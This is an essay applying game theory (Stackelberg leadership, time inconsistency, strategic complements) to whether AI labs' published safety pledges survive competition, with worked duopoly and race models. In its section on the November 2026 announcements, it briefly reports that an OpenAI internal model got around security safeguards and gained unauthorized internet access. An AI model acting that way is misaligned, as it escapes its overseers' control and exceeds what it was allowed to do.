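# Time inconsistency and AI safety pledges: whether a lab's published commitment survives its rivals' moves, and what could bind it

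## Leaders, followers and published safety pledges

A safety pledge is an AI lab's public promise to do, or not do, something for the sake of safety. Since 2023, frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published many of these pledges. The most important ones concern models that do not exist yet. A lab promises not to train or release a model with some dangerous ability until it has certain safeguards in place. Its rivals read the promise and make their own plans. Perhaps a year or two later, the model is nearly ready but the safeguards are not, and the lab has to decide whether to keep its promise.

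Game theorists have studied promises like these for decades, mostly in settings unrelated to AI. Their main result is that a player who announces a plan in order to influence somebody else will often prefer a different plan once that person has reacted. If the same is true of AI labs, their pledges are weakest just when keeping them starts to require a sacrifice.

### The announcements of November 2026

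On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model (the long first stage of training) until at least January to work on safety and security. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at some disadvantage against competitors. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This suggests investors did not mind the delay, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how much a delay that may last months will hurt the company.

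The delay is already under way. In the same announcement, Anthropic also promised that whenever it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented the company's actions as first steps towards rules that he wants lawmakers to impose on every frontier lab.

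Suppose Anthropic trains such a model, and on the third day of the wait a rival releases a stronger one. Each of the eleven remaining days now looks more damaging to Anthropic than it did in November. Does Anthropic still wait?

A lab would probably keep a promise to wait only 14 days. Amodei proposes legislation requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and the gap between the two gives some idea of how much a lab will do alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day offer would give the world 84 days over six more generations of models, which he finds absurdly small. His complaint is about safety, but the size of a promise also affects how labs respond to it. Unlike promises that demand more, a two-week wait is easy to keep, so the lab has little reason to abandon it and a rival has little reason to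 change plans.

### Best responses, commitment and time inconsistency

Two labs, A and B, are each deciding how many weeks to test a new model before release. Longer testing lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt both of them, but shorter testing wins customers. A's *best response* is the number of weeks that suits A best, given B's choice. In a *Nash outcome*, named after the mathematician John Nash, each lab's choice is its best response to the other's, so neither would change on its own. The labs end up at a Nash outcome if neither can commit to a choice, and this can be bad for both. For example, both might test for two weeks even though both would be happier if both tested for eight.

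Now A goes first and fixes its testing at eight weeks, and B sees this before choosing. A is the *Stackelberg leader*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets in which one firm sets its output before another does. B is the *follower*. A can now look for the choice that leaves it best off after B has reacted, rather than the best reply to a given choice by B. The *value of commitment* is A's payoff when it cannot depart from its announcement, minus its payoff in the Nash outcome.

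Suppose B responds to A's announcement by lengthening its own tests to six weeks. A chose eight weeks to influence B, and B has now responded. With B testing for six weeks, eight may well be too many for A, and perhaps five would suit it better. If A is still free to change, it will want to. This is *time inconsistency*: a plan that is best when the player announces it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened in between. If B works out in advance that A will go back to five weeks, the announcement of eight won't influence B in the first place.

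The condition that nothing unforeseen happens separates time inconsistency from ordinary learning. A lab is learning when it drops a safeguard after discovering that the safeguard doesn't work, but not when it drops one because a rival carried on regardless, which anyone could have predicted.

The old illustration is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing but knew that their song would make him want to steer towards them and that he would drown. While still out of earshot, he had his crew stop their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he asked for release. He did ask, and they tied him tighter. He learned nothing new at the island, since he had already predicted his change of mind and arranged for it not to matter. Anthropic employees have described their company's policy as a way of tying itself to the mast. The comparison fits labs badly in one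 respect, because the rope did not change how the Sirens sang, whereas competitors can see a lab's pledge and part of its purpose may be to change what they do.

### What a safety framework contains

A lab's most important pledges are in its *safety framework*, the document that sets out dangerous capability thresholds and what the lab will do when a model reaches them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea, and Anthropic published the first such company policy in September 2023 under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. In its opening lines, Anthropic (2023) made a "public commitment" to a framework that "will evolve over time", and most later argument about the policy is over which of those two phrases to take more seriously. Anthropic said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, that it was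 adopting its protocols unilaterally. It highlighted its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that have since built on these frameworks.

A typical pledge has an if-then form: if a model can do X, the lab will adopt safeguards Y and hold the model back until they are in place. The second major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) is a good example because it spells out the steps.

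One of its thresholds covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Crossing it triggered a package of safeguards that Anthropic named ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. The deployment safeguards were meant to protect against persistent attempts by users to misuse the model. The security safeguards were meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

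To find out whether a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic promised a full assessment whenever the model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. "Notably more capable" meant either a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated refinements after the initial training. If Anthropic could not show that the model fell well short of the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

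If Anthropic could not put ASL-3 in place at once, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those measures were not good enough, the company would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. In the meantime, it would not train any model of equal or greater ability. If a model in training became as capable as the one that needed protecting, it would pause training until the ASL-3 security measures were working. The deployment measures could come later. Anthropic expected to need the harshest of these steps rarely, if ever.

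Of all these steps, pausing training is the most vulnerable to competition. A lab that filters its chatbot's answers more strictly loses some customers, but one that stops training while others continue may lose its place at the frontier and, with it, the revenue that pays for its next model. Anthropic foresaw that a rival might not slow down. In a footnote to its 2024 policy, it said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its models would then add little to the existing danger.

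### Two meanings of "leader"

In everyday talk about AI, the leader is the lab with the best model. Amodei uses the word that way when he describes his "Race to the Top", the strategy of adopting responsible practices so that competitors feel pressure to copy them. For example, he says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in it. He argues that the strategy works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward with more force, but still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses "lead" to refer to capability, in a clause headed "Anthropic in the lead". Under this clause, the company will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained,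 provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The Stackelberg leader is the player who commits first, knowing that others will observe the commitment and respond. A lab can lead in this sense without having the best model. Anthropic was trying to do so when it published the first scaling policy in September 2023, while OpenAI had the strongest public model, GPT-4. Conversely, a lab with the best model is a follower if it publishes nothing and waits to see which safeguards its rivals adopt.

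The two kinds of leadership are still related. A lab that is far ahead can survive a delay that would ruin a lab in third place, and its rivals may pay more attention to what it does. Amodei's claim about pulling others upward implies that being ahead makes a lab a more effective Stackelberg leader. His recruiting story supports this a little, but he heads the company in question, and the story concerns practices that attract staff, which are likely to be easier to copy than a pause in training.

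A published pledge commits a lab only to the extent that the pledge is hard to escape. If the lab remains free to change it, the lab has only made an announcement, even if it published before its rivals.

### Breach, amendment and renegotiation

*Breach* means breaking a pledge that is still in force. Anthropic has acknowledged some minor breaches on the web page where it logs changes to its policy. In an October 2024 entry, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had completed its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

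*Amendment* means that a lab rewrites its pledge under its own rules. In the same update, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That may well be right, but the change also meant that a round of tests three days past the three-month mark would no longer be late.

Anthropic's policy is easy to amend. Under the 2026 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. No one else has to agree. Anthropic must publish the new text and a record of the differences by the day the change takes effect. The company went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Several made small repairs, but the February 2026 version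 was a complete rewrite, in which Anthropic stopped promising to keep its models' risk acceptably low regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now calls the policy "our voluntary framework".

*Renegotiation* means getting a release from whoever has the right to enforce the pledge. A company that has promised its bank to keep a certain amount of cash in reserve, for example, must ask the bank before changing the loan agreement, and the bank can refuse or demand something in return. A published safety policy usually gives nobody the right to refuse a change. Employees, customers and rival labs may rely on the policy, but the lab can change it without asking them.

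When a lab amends its pledge to remove a safeguard, the effect on a rival is close to that of a breach. A rival deciding whether to match the safeguard wants to know if it will still be there next year, and the lab's reasons for removing it make little difference. It is often unfair, though, to treat an amendment as a sign of bad faith. Anyone who wrote rules in 2023 for models that nobody had yet built was going to get some of them wrong, and a lab that could never correct its rules would end up spending effort on safeguards that did no good.

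Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedural commitments, and it lets staff report violations anonymously. These measures can catch a breach, but a lab that amends a rule before acting against the original version hasn't committed one. Ulysses guarded against changing his own instructions by telling his crew to ignore any later orders.

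### What decides whether a pledge lasts

In 2024 Anthropic offered its safety pledge as a prototype for other companies and aimed to set a new industry standard. Rivals may match a lab's restraint, ignore it, or treat it as a chance to get ahead. A pledge that influences no rivals has no value as a Stackelberg leader's commitment, though it can still be worth making because it also serves as an operating procedure inside the lab.

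Whether a lab later gains by dropping its safety pledge depends on what its rivals have done since it made the pledge, whether they can reverse course as quickly as the lab can, and how staff, customers and governments would react. If abandoning its safeguards would leave the lab worse off, nothing needs to bind it to them.

When a lab stands to gain from breaking its pledge, whether it keeps the pledge depends on whether anything stops it. The obstacle might be a board that refuses its approval, a contract, a regulator, or only the embarrassment of going back on a public promise. These differ greatly in how much pressure they can withstand.

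## Why the leader wants to deviate after the follower has moved

The simplest game in which a leader comes to regret its own plan is the two-seller market that von Stackelberg (2011) described in *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (first published in German in 1934). With small numbers, one can solve the whole game by hand.

### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms, A and B, make the same product, and the margin on each unit (the price minus the cost of making it) is 12 minus their total output. If they make 8 units between them, each unit earns 4. A firm's profit is its own output times the margin.

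If B makes y units, A's profit from making x units is x(12 − y − x). This profit is zero when A makes either nothing or 12 − y units, and it peaks halfway between. So A's best response is (12 − y)/2, and B's best response has the same form.

If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units. This is the Nash outcome, because a firm's best reply to a rival making 4 units is half of 12 − 4, which is also 4. The margin is 4 and each firm earns 16.

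If A moves first, it knows that making x will lead B to make (12 − x)/2, which leaves a margin of the same amount. A's profit is therefore x(12 − x)/2, which peaks at x = 6. B responds with 3 and the margin falls to 3, so A earns 18, a gain of 2 from commitment, and B earns 9.

Once B's output is fixed at 3, A's most profitable output is half of 12 − 3, or 4.5 units, rather than 6. Making 4.5 units would raise the margin to 4.5 and A's profit to 20.25.

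| | A's output | B's output | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| A leads and keeps its plan | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| A leads, then revises | 4.5 | 3 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

B gains from the revision too, because A's output cut raises the price for both of them, and only their customers lose. By contrast, a lab that pledges eight weeks of safety testing and then does five exposes its rival to more risk than the rival had counted on. The leader's temptation is the same in both cases, since it depends only on the leader's own payoff.

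The proportions do not depend on the number 12. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (Van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) gives formulas for a market of any size. By these formulas, when costs are equal, the leader's profit is one-eighth above its Nash profit. Revising the plan after the follower has moved would raise that profit by another eighth.

If B foresees this, it expects A to make 4.5 units instead of the announced 6, and so plans to make 3.75 instead of 3. A's best response to 3.75 is 4.125, and B's best response to that is about 3.94. Each further round of reasoning brings both firms closer to 4, the only output at which B's forecast of A is correct and A has no reason to depart from it. Each firm then earns 16, the same as if A had announced nothing. A would have been better off if it had been forced to make the 6 units.

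### The general condition

The same reasoning works for any smooth game. Let x be the leader's action, y the follower's, U(x, y) the leader's payoff and r(x) the follower's best response to x. A leader that cannot go back on its choice picks x to maximise U(x, r(x)).

A small increase in x changes the leader's payoff in two ways. There is a direct effect, U_x, which is the change in payoff per unit of x with y held still. There is also an effect through the follower, who changes y by r′(x) for each unit of x, and each unit of y is worth U_y to the leader. At the leader's best choice the two effects cancel:

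U_x + U_y · r′(x) = 0, and therefore U_x = −U_y · r′(x).

After the follower has moved, y no longer depends on x, so the second effect disappears and only U_x remains. Unless U_x is zero, the leader gains by shifting x a little in one direction or the other.

In the duopoly, when A produces 6 and B produces 3, U_x is 12 − 2x − y, or −3. B cuts half a unit for every unit A adds, and each unit B cuts raises A's profit by 6, because A sells 6 units at the higher price. B's response therefore contributes +3, which cancels the −3. Once B's output is fixed, only the −3 remains, so A's profit rises at a rate of 3 per unit as it starts to cut output.

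The gap that tempts the leader is also the source of its extra profit. At the Nash outcome, A makes 4. U_x is zero there because 4 is A's best response, so a tiny increase in output costs A almost nothing directly, while B's retreat is worth 2 per unit. The direct cost of each further increase grows as A expands, until at 6 it equals the gain from B's retreat. A earned its extra profit by moving into a range of outputs that it would never have chosen if B's output were fixed. Heifetz (2012), in *Commitment*, attributes the leader's advantage to this ability to bind itself to an action that is not optimal for it in the end. A decision-maker with nobody to influence would have no use for this ability.

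Suppose the leader's plan is its best response to what the follower does. The follower is also making a best response, so the two actions form a Nash outcome. If the game has only one Nash outcome, the leader earns what it would have earned without leading. Any plan that earns the leader more is therefore one it will want to change after the follower has moved. In such a game, a lab that gains from a pledge by influencing its rivals will later want to break it.

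### Leaders with no wish to change

A leader doesn't always want to deviate. It has no incentive to do so when U_x is zero, which happens if r′(x) is zero, meaning that the follower ignores small changes in what the leader does, or if U_y is zero, meaning that the leader doesn't care what the follower does. In either case the leader's plan is its ordinary best response, and announcing it to influence the follower served no purpose.

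The leader's choice may also be at the limit of what it can do, which mathematicians call a corner solution. Suppose A's factory can make at most 3 units. A leads with 3 and B responds with 4.5. A would now like to make 3.75 but can't, so it keeps to its plan.

Lumpy choices can protect a plan in a similar way. Suppose A's machinery can produce only 6 units or 2. A leads with 6 and B responds with 3. A would then profit from cutting to 4.5, but its machinery can't produce that amount, and cutting to 2 would reduce its profit from 18 to 14, so it stays at 6. This probably matters for safety pledges, because a lab can weaken many of them by degrees. It can shorten a test by a week, or lengthen the interval between evaluations, without giving up the practice. A pledge that a lab must either keep in full or abandon may be safer than one it can weaken gradually.

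Some games have several Nash outcomes, and the leader can pick the one it likes best. Suppose two labs would both benefit from reporting accidents in a common format, but each prefers its own. If one lab publishes its format first, the other adopts it, and the first has no reason to switch afterwards. Moving first helps the leader because the labs might otherwise have settled on the other format, but nobody has to enforce the leader's choice.

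Even where the leader is tempted to deviate, the gain may not last. A earns 20.25 only while B cannot move from 3. If B can react to A's cut, it will expand, and the two firms will drift towards 4 and 4, where A earns 16, less than the 18 it had before. A's gain therefore depends on B being slower to change course. A rival lab that lengthened its tests in response to a pledge can shorten them again within weeks, but one that signed a five-year contract with an outside tester may be bound for much longer.

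### Output already made and output only announced

In Stackelberg's model, the leader never deviates because it has already made its 6 units by the time the follower sees them. Heifetz explains that the leader would prefer a smaller quantity if it could choose again, but it cannot choose again under the rules. Time inconsistency arises when the leader has only announced its output and can still change it.

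Even finished goods are not a perfect commitment, since A could throw some away. Whether it would do so depends on how much they cost to make. With 6 units in A's warehouse and 3 units from B on the market, selling the last unit changes A's revenue by the unit cost minus 3. If each unit cost 5 to make, selling the last one adds 2 to revenue, so A sells all 6, because it has already spent the money it would have saved by making fewer. If the units cost nothing to make, A does better to sell 4.5 and throw away the rest, and B, knowing this, would have made more than 3.

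A firm can commit to producing more by making the goods in advance, and some safety measures work the same way. Once a lab has rebuilt its data centres to resist theft or paid for a round of tests, it saves little by undoing the work. But a lab cannot do its waiting in advance. Once Anthropic has begun its 14-day wait, it can still cancel the days that remain. A lab can also at any moment break a promise not to train or not to release a model, although it cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them.

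Most real announcements lie between finished goods and cheap talk, because changing them costs something. *Production targets* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) studies two firms that set output targets, let each other see them, and pay an increasing price for each revision. In the paper's simplest example, translated into the 12-unit market, both firms start with plans to make 4. Each raises its target to about 4.28 in an attempt to lead, then cuts back to a final output of about 4.07. Neither firm becomes the leader, and both earn slightly less than in the Nash outcome.

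Caruana and Einav compared this pattern with the monthly production targets that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler set between 1965 and 1995, which a trade journal printed up to six months before production. Six months ahead, the targets exceeded actual production by about 5% on average. The excess grew to about 10% two to three months ahead and then shrank. Optimism could explain why the targets were too high, but it explains less well why they rose before they fell. Caruana and Einav accept that the companies may also have been using targets to share information about demand, and the pattern varied a good deal from one production month to another. Still, it fits the idea that an announcement that costs something to revise influences rivals a little, and that its maker then partly abandons it. If labs' pledges work the same way, we would expect labs to dilute them more often than drop them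 outright.

The carmakers got into trouble because they all tried to lead at once. If both firms in the 12-unit market commit to 6 units, the margin is zero and neither earns anything. The economist Thomas Schelling warned in 1960 that fear of such a "Stackelberg war" might stop a player from committing at all. Van Damme and Hurkens analysed a game in which each firm can commit early or wait, and concluded that the firm with lower costs will lead, because it loses less if both commit early.

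### Plans that run over many dates

A safety framework applies to one model after another for years, so a lab has many chances to reconsider it. In the early 1970s, control theorists worked out how such chances affect a Stackelberg leader. In ordinary planning problems, if a plan is best at the start, the remainder of it is still the best plan at any later date. This property is called the "principle of optimality". *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games* (Cruz, 1975), drawing on *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games* (Simaan and Cruz, 1973), explains that the leader's plan generally lacks this property, though the follower's plan has it as long as the leader keeps to its own.

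Suppose that A and B compete in the same market every year, and that B has to fix its output a year ahead. At the start, A's best plan is to make 6 units every year from next year on. If B believes this, it sets next year's output at 3. When next year comes, A recalculates its best plan. B's output for that year is already fixed, so A makes 4.5. B's output for the following year is still open, so A again announces 6. A repeats this every year, always planning to make 6 units later but never carrying out more than the first step of any plan. Cruz made the general point that a leader who recalculates at each date may implement only the first interval of each plan. B will presumably notice, and both then go back to making 4 units each every year.

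One remedy is for A to consider only plans whose later steps it would still choose when it reached them. Cruz defined such a strategy by working backwards from the final date. The leader would not want to revise it, so followers can believe it. But the leader has ruled out every plan that depends on a promise it would later regret, so it can never do better than a leader with full power to commit. In this example, A's only remaining plan is to make 4 every year.

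Economists know the problem best from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which applied it to governments. They called a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that later policies will be chosen the same way. They claimed that consistent policies are generally not the best ones.

Their two-period argument has the same structure as the duopoly. The public makes a decision in the first period that depends partly on what it expects the government to do in the second. A government making its plan at the outset counts the effect of its second-period policy on that earlier decision. When the second period arrives the decision is in the past, and the government leaves the effect out. In symbols, the first calculation contains an additional term,

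(effect of second-period policy on the public's first decision) × (effect of that decision on welfare),

and the two calculations agree only if one of the factors is zero. These correspond to r′(x) and U_y in the leader's problem.

For example, a government may want nobody to build houses on a flood plain, and so announce that it will not pay for dams there. But if people do build, the government will want to protect them. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government then pays for the dams. The same problem arises with patents. The promise of a patent encourages someone to work on an invention, but once the invention exists, society would gain from letting everyone copy it immediately.

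In a well-known example of time inconsistency, a government can lower unemployment for a while by creating more inflation than people expect, so it is tempted to inflate when people expect stable prices. People come to anticipate this, and expected inflation rises until the government no longer wants to add more. The country ends up with higher inflation and no lower unemployment.

A leader can want to deviate without acting in bad faith or being short-sighted. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) emphasises that the problem arises even when the government wants exactly what its citizens want. The government in Kydland and Prescott weighs all the future consequences of each decision, but when the time comes to act, it has no reason to take into account the effect its policy had on decisions people made earlier.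 A lab's leaders could likewise care a great deal about safety, think carefully about the long run, and still find at each review that the pledge requires slightly too much.

Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people have some idea of how policy will change with circumstances, not that they forecast it perfectly. Rival labs easily meet that standard, since they face similar choices and can read one another's policies, including the clauses that permit changes.

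### Committing to odds, and leading more than one rival

The leader can also commit to a *mixed strategy*, choosing its action at random with announced probabilities. Tax audits are a standard example. Suppose an audit costs the tax office 1, undetected cheating costs it 4, and an audit recovers whatever a cheat has taken. A taxpayer gains 1 by cheating undetected and loses 3 if caught. When the two sides choose at the same time, the office audits a quarter of the time, the taxpayer cheats a quarter of the time, and the office loses 1 on average. If the office can instead bind itself to audit slightly more than a quarter of the time, the taxpayer would lose on average by cheating and so stays honest. The office then loses only a little over 0.25 on average.

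The office will then be tempted to stop auditing, since everyone is honest and each audit wastes money. Randomising doesn't remove this time inconsistency, and it makes it harder to notice when the office abandons its policy, because taxpayers see individual audits but not the probability of an audit.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in two-player games of this kind, the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those it could get if both players moved at once. Intuitively, a leader can always announce the odds it would have used anyway. The hard part of the proof concerns followers who are indifferent between several responses and might pick one the leader dislikes. The theorem assumes that the leader is bound by its announcement, so it does not cover a leader that can still revise it.

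The frontier has more than two labs. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* also covers games with three or more players, where most of its conclusions no longer hold. Moving first can still benefit the leader in these games. With one leader and two followers in the 12-unit market, the leader still produces 6 and each follower produces 2. The leader earns 12, a third more than the 9 it would earn in the Nash outcome, whereas with one follower the gain was an eighth. The temptation to deviate is also larger, because once the followers are fixed at 2 each, the leader could cut its output to 4 and earn 16, a third more than 12.

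Committing first can leave the leader worse off in games where the followers need to coordinate with each other. Suppose A hides in one of two rooms while B and C each search one, and A pays them a prize only if both search the room it is in. If all three choose at once, A pays at most a quarter of the time in any Nash outcome. B and C cannot both always search the left room, because A would then always hide in the right one. If A instead leads and is bound to choose by a fair coin toss, B and C can both search the left room, since A is no longer free to avoid them, and A pays half the time. Announcing different odds doesn't protect A, because B and C can both search the likelier room.

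A lab that binds itself in front of several competitors takes a risk, because each rival learns what it will do and that the others know it too. This may let the rivals settle into a pattern that would have been too risky for them while the lab could still respond. For example, two rivals might each hesitate to rush a product to market if they thought the leading lab could answer with a launch. If that lab has bound itself to a long delay, each rival only has to worry about the other.

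## Whether rivals follow a lab's restraint or take advantage of it

The leader in the 12-unit market gains by committing to aggression, and afterwards it would like to ease off. A lab that publishes a safety pledge instead commits to more caution than it would otherwise choose, hopes that its rivals will become more cautious too, and is later tempted to be more aggressive. The leader's problem applies to safety pledges only if rivals respond to restraint with restraint, but they might instead see a slower competitor as an opportunity.

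### Complements and substitutes

*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) named these two cases. Actions are *strategic complements* if one player doing more makes the other want to do more, and *strategic substitutes* if it makes the other want to do less. Output in the 12-unit market is a strategic substitute, since B cuts half a unit for every unit A adds. Prices are usually strategic complements. When one petrol station raises its price, the station across the road can raise its own without losing as many customers.

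Whether a firm benefits from looking aggressive depends on whether its actions and its rivals' are substitutes or complements. A firm that spends heavily on a large factory with low running costs is preparing to compete hard. If actions are substitutes, its rivals retreat, and the firm gains from their retreat as well as from its lower costs. If they are complements, the rivals fight back. Bulow and colleagues showed that firms facing complements will deliberately underinvest in fixed costs. Earlier studies had emphasised excess capacity because they concentrated on keeping new competitors out.

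Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, turned this into a taxonomy of commitments. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* summarises it with the example of a company deciding whether to enter a market against Sony. A "top dog", such as Stackelberg's leader, commits to being tough so that its rivals will be soft. A "fat cat" commits to being soft so that its rivals will be soft too. A company with a "lean and hungry look" avoids a commitment that would make it soft, because its rivals would respond by getting tough. A lab that pledges restraint hopes to be a fat cat, but if its rivals would respond by getting tough, the taxonomy's advice is not to make the pledge.

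One lab's caution could plausibly make its rivals more careful (a strategic complement) or less careful (a strategic substitute). If one lab starts publishing its safety tests, customers may come to expect them from every lab, which gives the others more reason to test. A lab that delays a launch may also relieve the pressure on rivals that were hurrying to keep up. But the delay leaves the market open to whoever launches next, which makes hurrying more rewarding. Labs also share some of the danger, so one lab's care makes the others a little safer, and they may decide they can be less careful themselves.

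### Two games in caution

Let x be a lab's own level of caution and y its rival's. In the first game, each lab's payoff is

2x + xy − x² + 4y.

The term 4y is what a lab gains from its rival's caution, and −x² is what it loses from its own, a loss that grows faster the more cautious the lab is. The term xy makes the two labs' caution complementary, because each unit of caution by the rival adds 1 to the value of another unit of the lab's own.

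If its rival chooses y, a lab's best response is 1 + y/2. If both labs choose at once, each picks 2 and earns 12. If A commits to x first, B responds with 1 + x/2. A's payoff is therefore 4 + 5x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 5. B then chooses 3.5, and A earns 16.5 while B earns 32.25.

With B at 3.5, A's best response is only 2.75, little more than half of what it promised. Dropping to 2.75 would raise A's payoff to 21.56 and cut B's to 15.38. B would still earn more than the original 12, but it would regret having believed A, because it could have earned 16.64 by choosing 2.375 had it known A would choose 2.75. As in the duopoly, if the rival foresees the change, both players return to the Nash outcome, here 2 and 2. A therefore gains 4.5 from something that holds it to its promise.

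In this game, the follower earns almost twice as much as the leader, whereas in the 12-unit market the leader earned 18 and the follower 9. So when caution is a complement, each lab wants the other to go first, and both may wait even though either could make both better off by leading.

The second game has the payoff

6x − xy − x² + 4y.

Here one lab's caution substitutes for the other's, and a lab's best response is 3 − y/2. If the labs choose at the same time, each again picks 2 and earns 12. If A commits first, B responds to x with 3 − x/2, and A's payoff is 12 + x − x²/2. This is highest at x = 1, so A does best by committing to less caution than the 2 it would otherwise choose. B makes up part of the shortfall by raising its own caution to 2.5. Once B has done so, A would like to be more careful than it announced.

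| | A's caution | B's caution | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either game, both choose at once | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Complements, A leads and keeps its plan | 5 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 32.25 |
| Complements, A leads, then revises | 2.75 | 3.5 | 21.56 | 15.38 |
| Substitutes, A leads and keeps its plan | 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 10.25 |
| Substitutes, A leads, then revises | 1.75 | 2.5 | 13.06 | 11.38 |

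The leader's condition, U_x = −U_y · r′(x), explains the difference. In both games, a rival's caution benefits the leader at the plans it chooses, so U_y is positive and U_x has the opposite sign to r′(x), the slope of the follower's response. If the follower responds to more caution by becoming more cautious, U_x is negative and the leader later wants less caution than it announced. If the follower responds by becoming less cautious, U_x is positive and the leader later wants more. Time inconsistency therefore threatens safety only in the first case, where caution is a complement.

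Suppose A pledges restraint in the second game anyway and chooses 3. B drops to 1.5, which cancels half of A's extra caution. A's payoff falls to 10.5, while B's rises to 14.25. If A then breaks the pledge, it recovers only part of its loss. Its best response to 1.5 is 2.25, which earns it 11.06, and it won't get back to 12 until B becomes more careful again.

In the second game, a rule requiring caution of 2.5 from both labs would give each a payoff of 12.5, slightly more than they get without it. So labs can benefit from a common rule that raises caution even when a lab acting alone would do best to commit to less caution.

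### One lab's restraint in a race for a prize

The first formal model of an AI race had no Stackelberg leader, a player who commits first and so influences the others, because each player makes just one final choice. The model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits with formalising the race to the bottom, in which competitors skimp on safety to get ahead. In the model, knowing too much about a rival's progress also makes a catastrophe more likely.

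*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models what happens when one of three labs holds back during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and serving customers takes the rest. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. Arriving first does not guarantee the prize, but a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by 2.5.

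Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, although it also means spending longer exposed to the dangers of the current level. For the speeds Gan compares, the first effect is larger, so delay reduces risk. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn. With Gan's numbers, this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A common rule that slows every lab equally needs to clear a hurdle of only 0.25%. Such a rule leaves each lab's chance of the prize unchanged, and it takes the whole hazard into account, whereas a racing lab counts only its own third.

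The racing labs use 50% of their computing power for capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The common rule that would be best for the three labs together cuts that share to 0.06%, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to 6%.

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend 50%. The gap between racing and a common rule is more informative than either number alone, but its size depends on how dangerous racing is. If racing carried a 25% risk, the common rule would reduce it to about 4%, a gap of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

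The next table shows what Gan found when one lab restrains itself and the other two choose their best responses.

| Restrained lab's capability research | Each rival's capability research | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk if the same limit binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

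The rivals slow down too, but not by much. Even when one lab almost stops, it achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring, and most of what it achieves comes from its own slowdown. Gan's hazard formula implies that the risk would fall to about 61% even if the rivals didn't react at all, so their reaction lowers it by only about four more percentage points.

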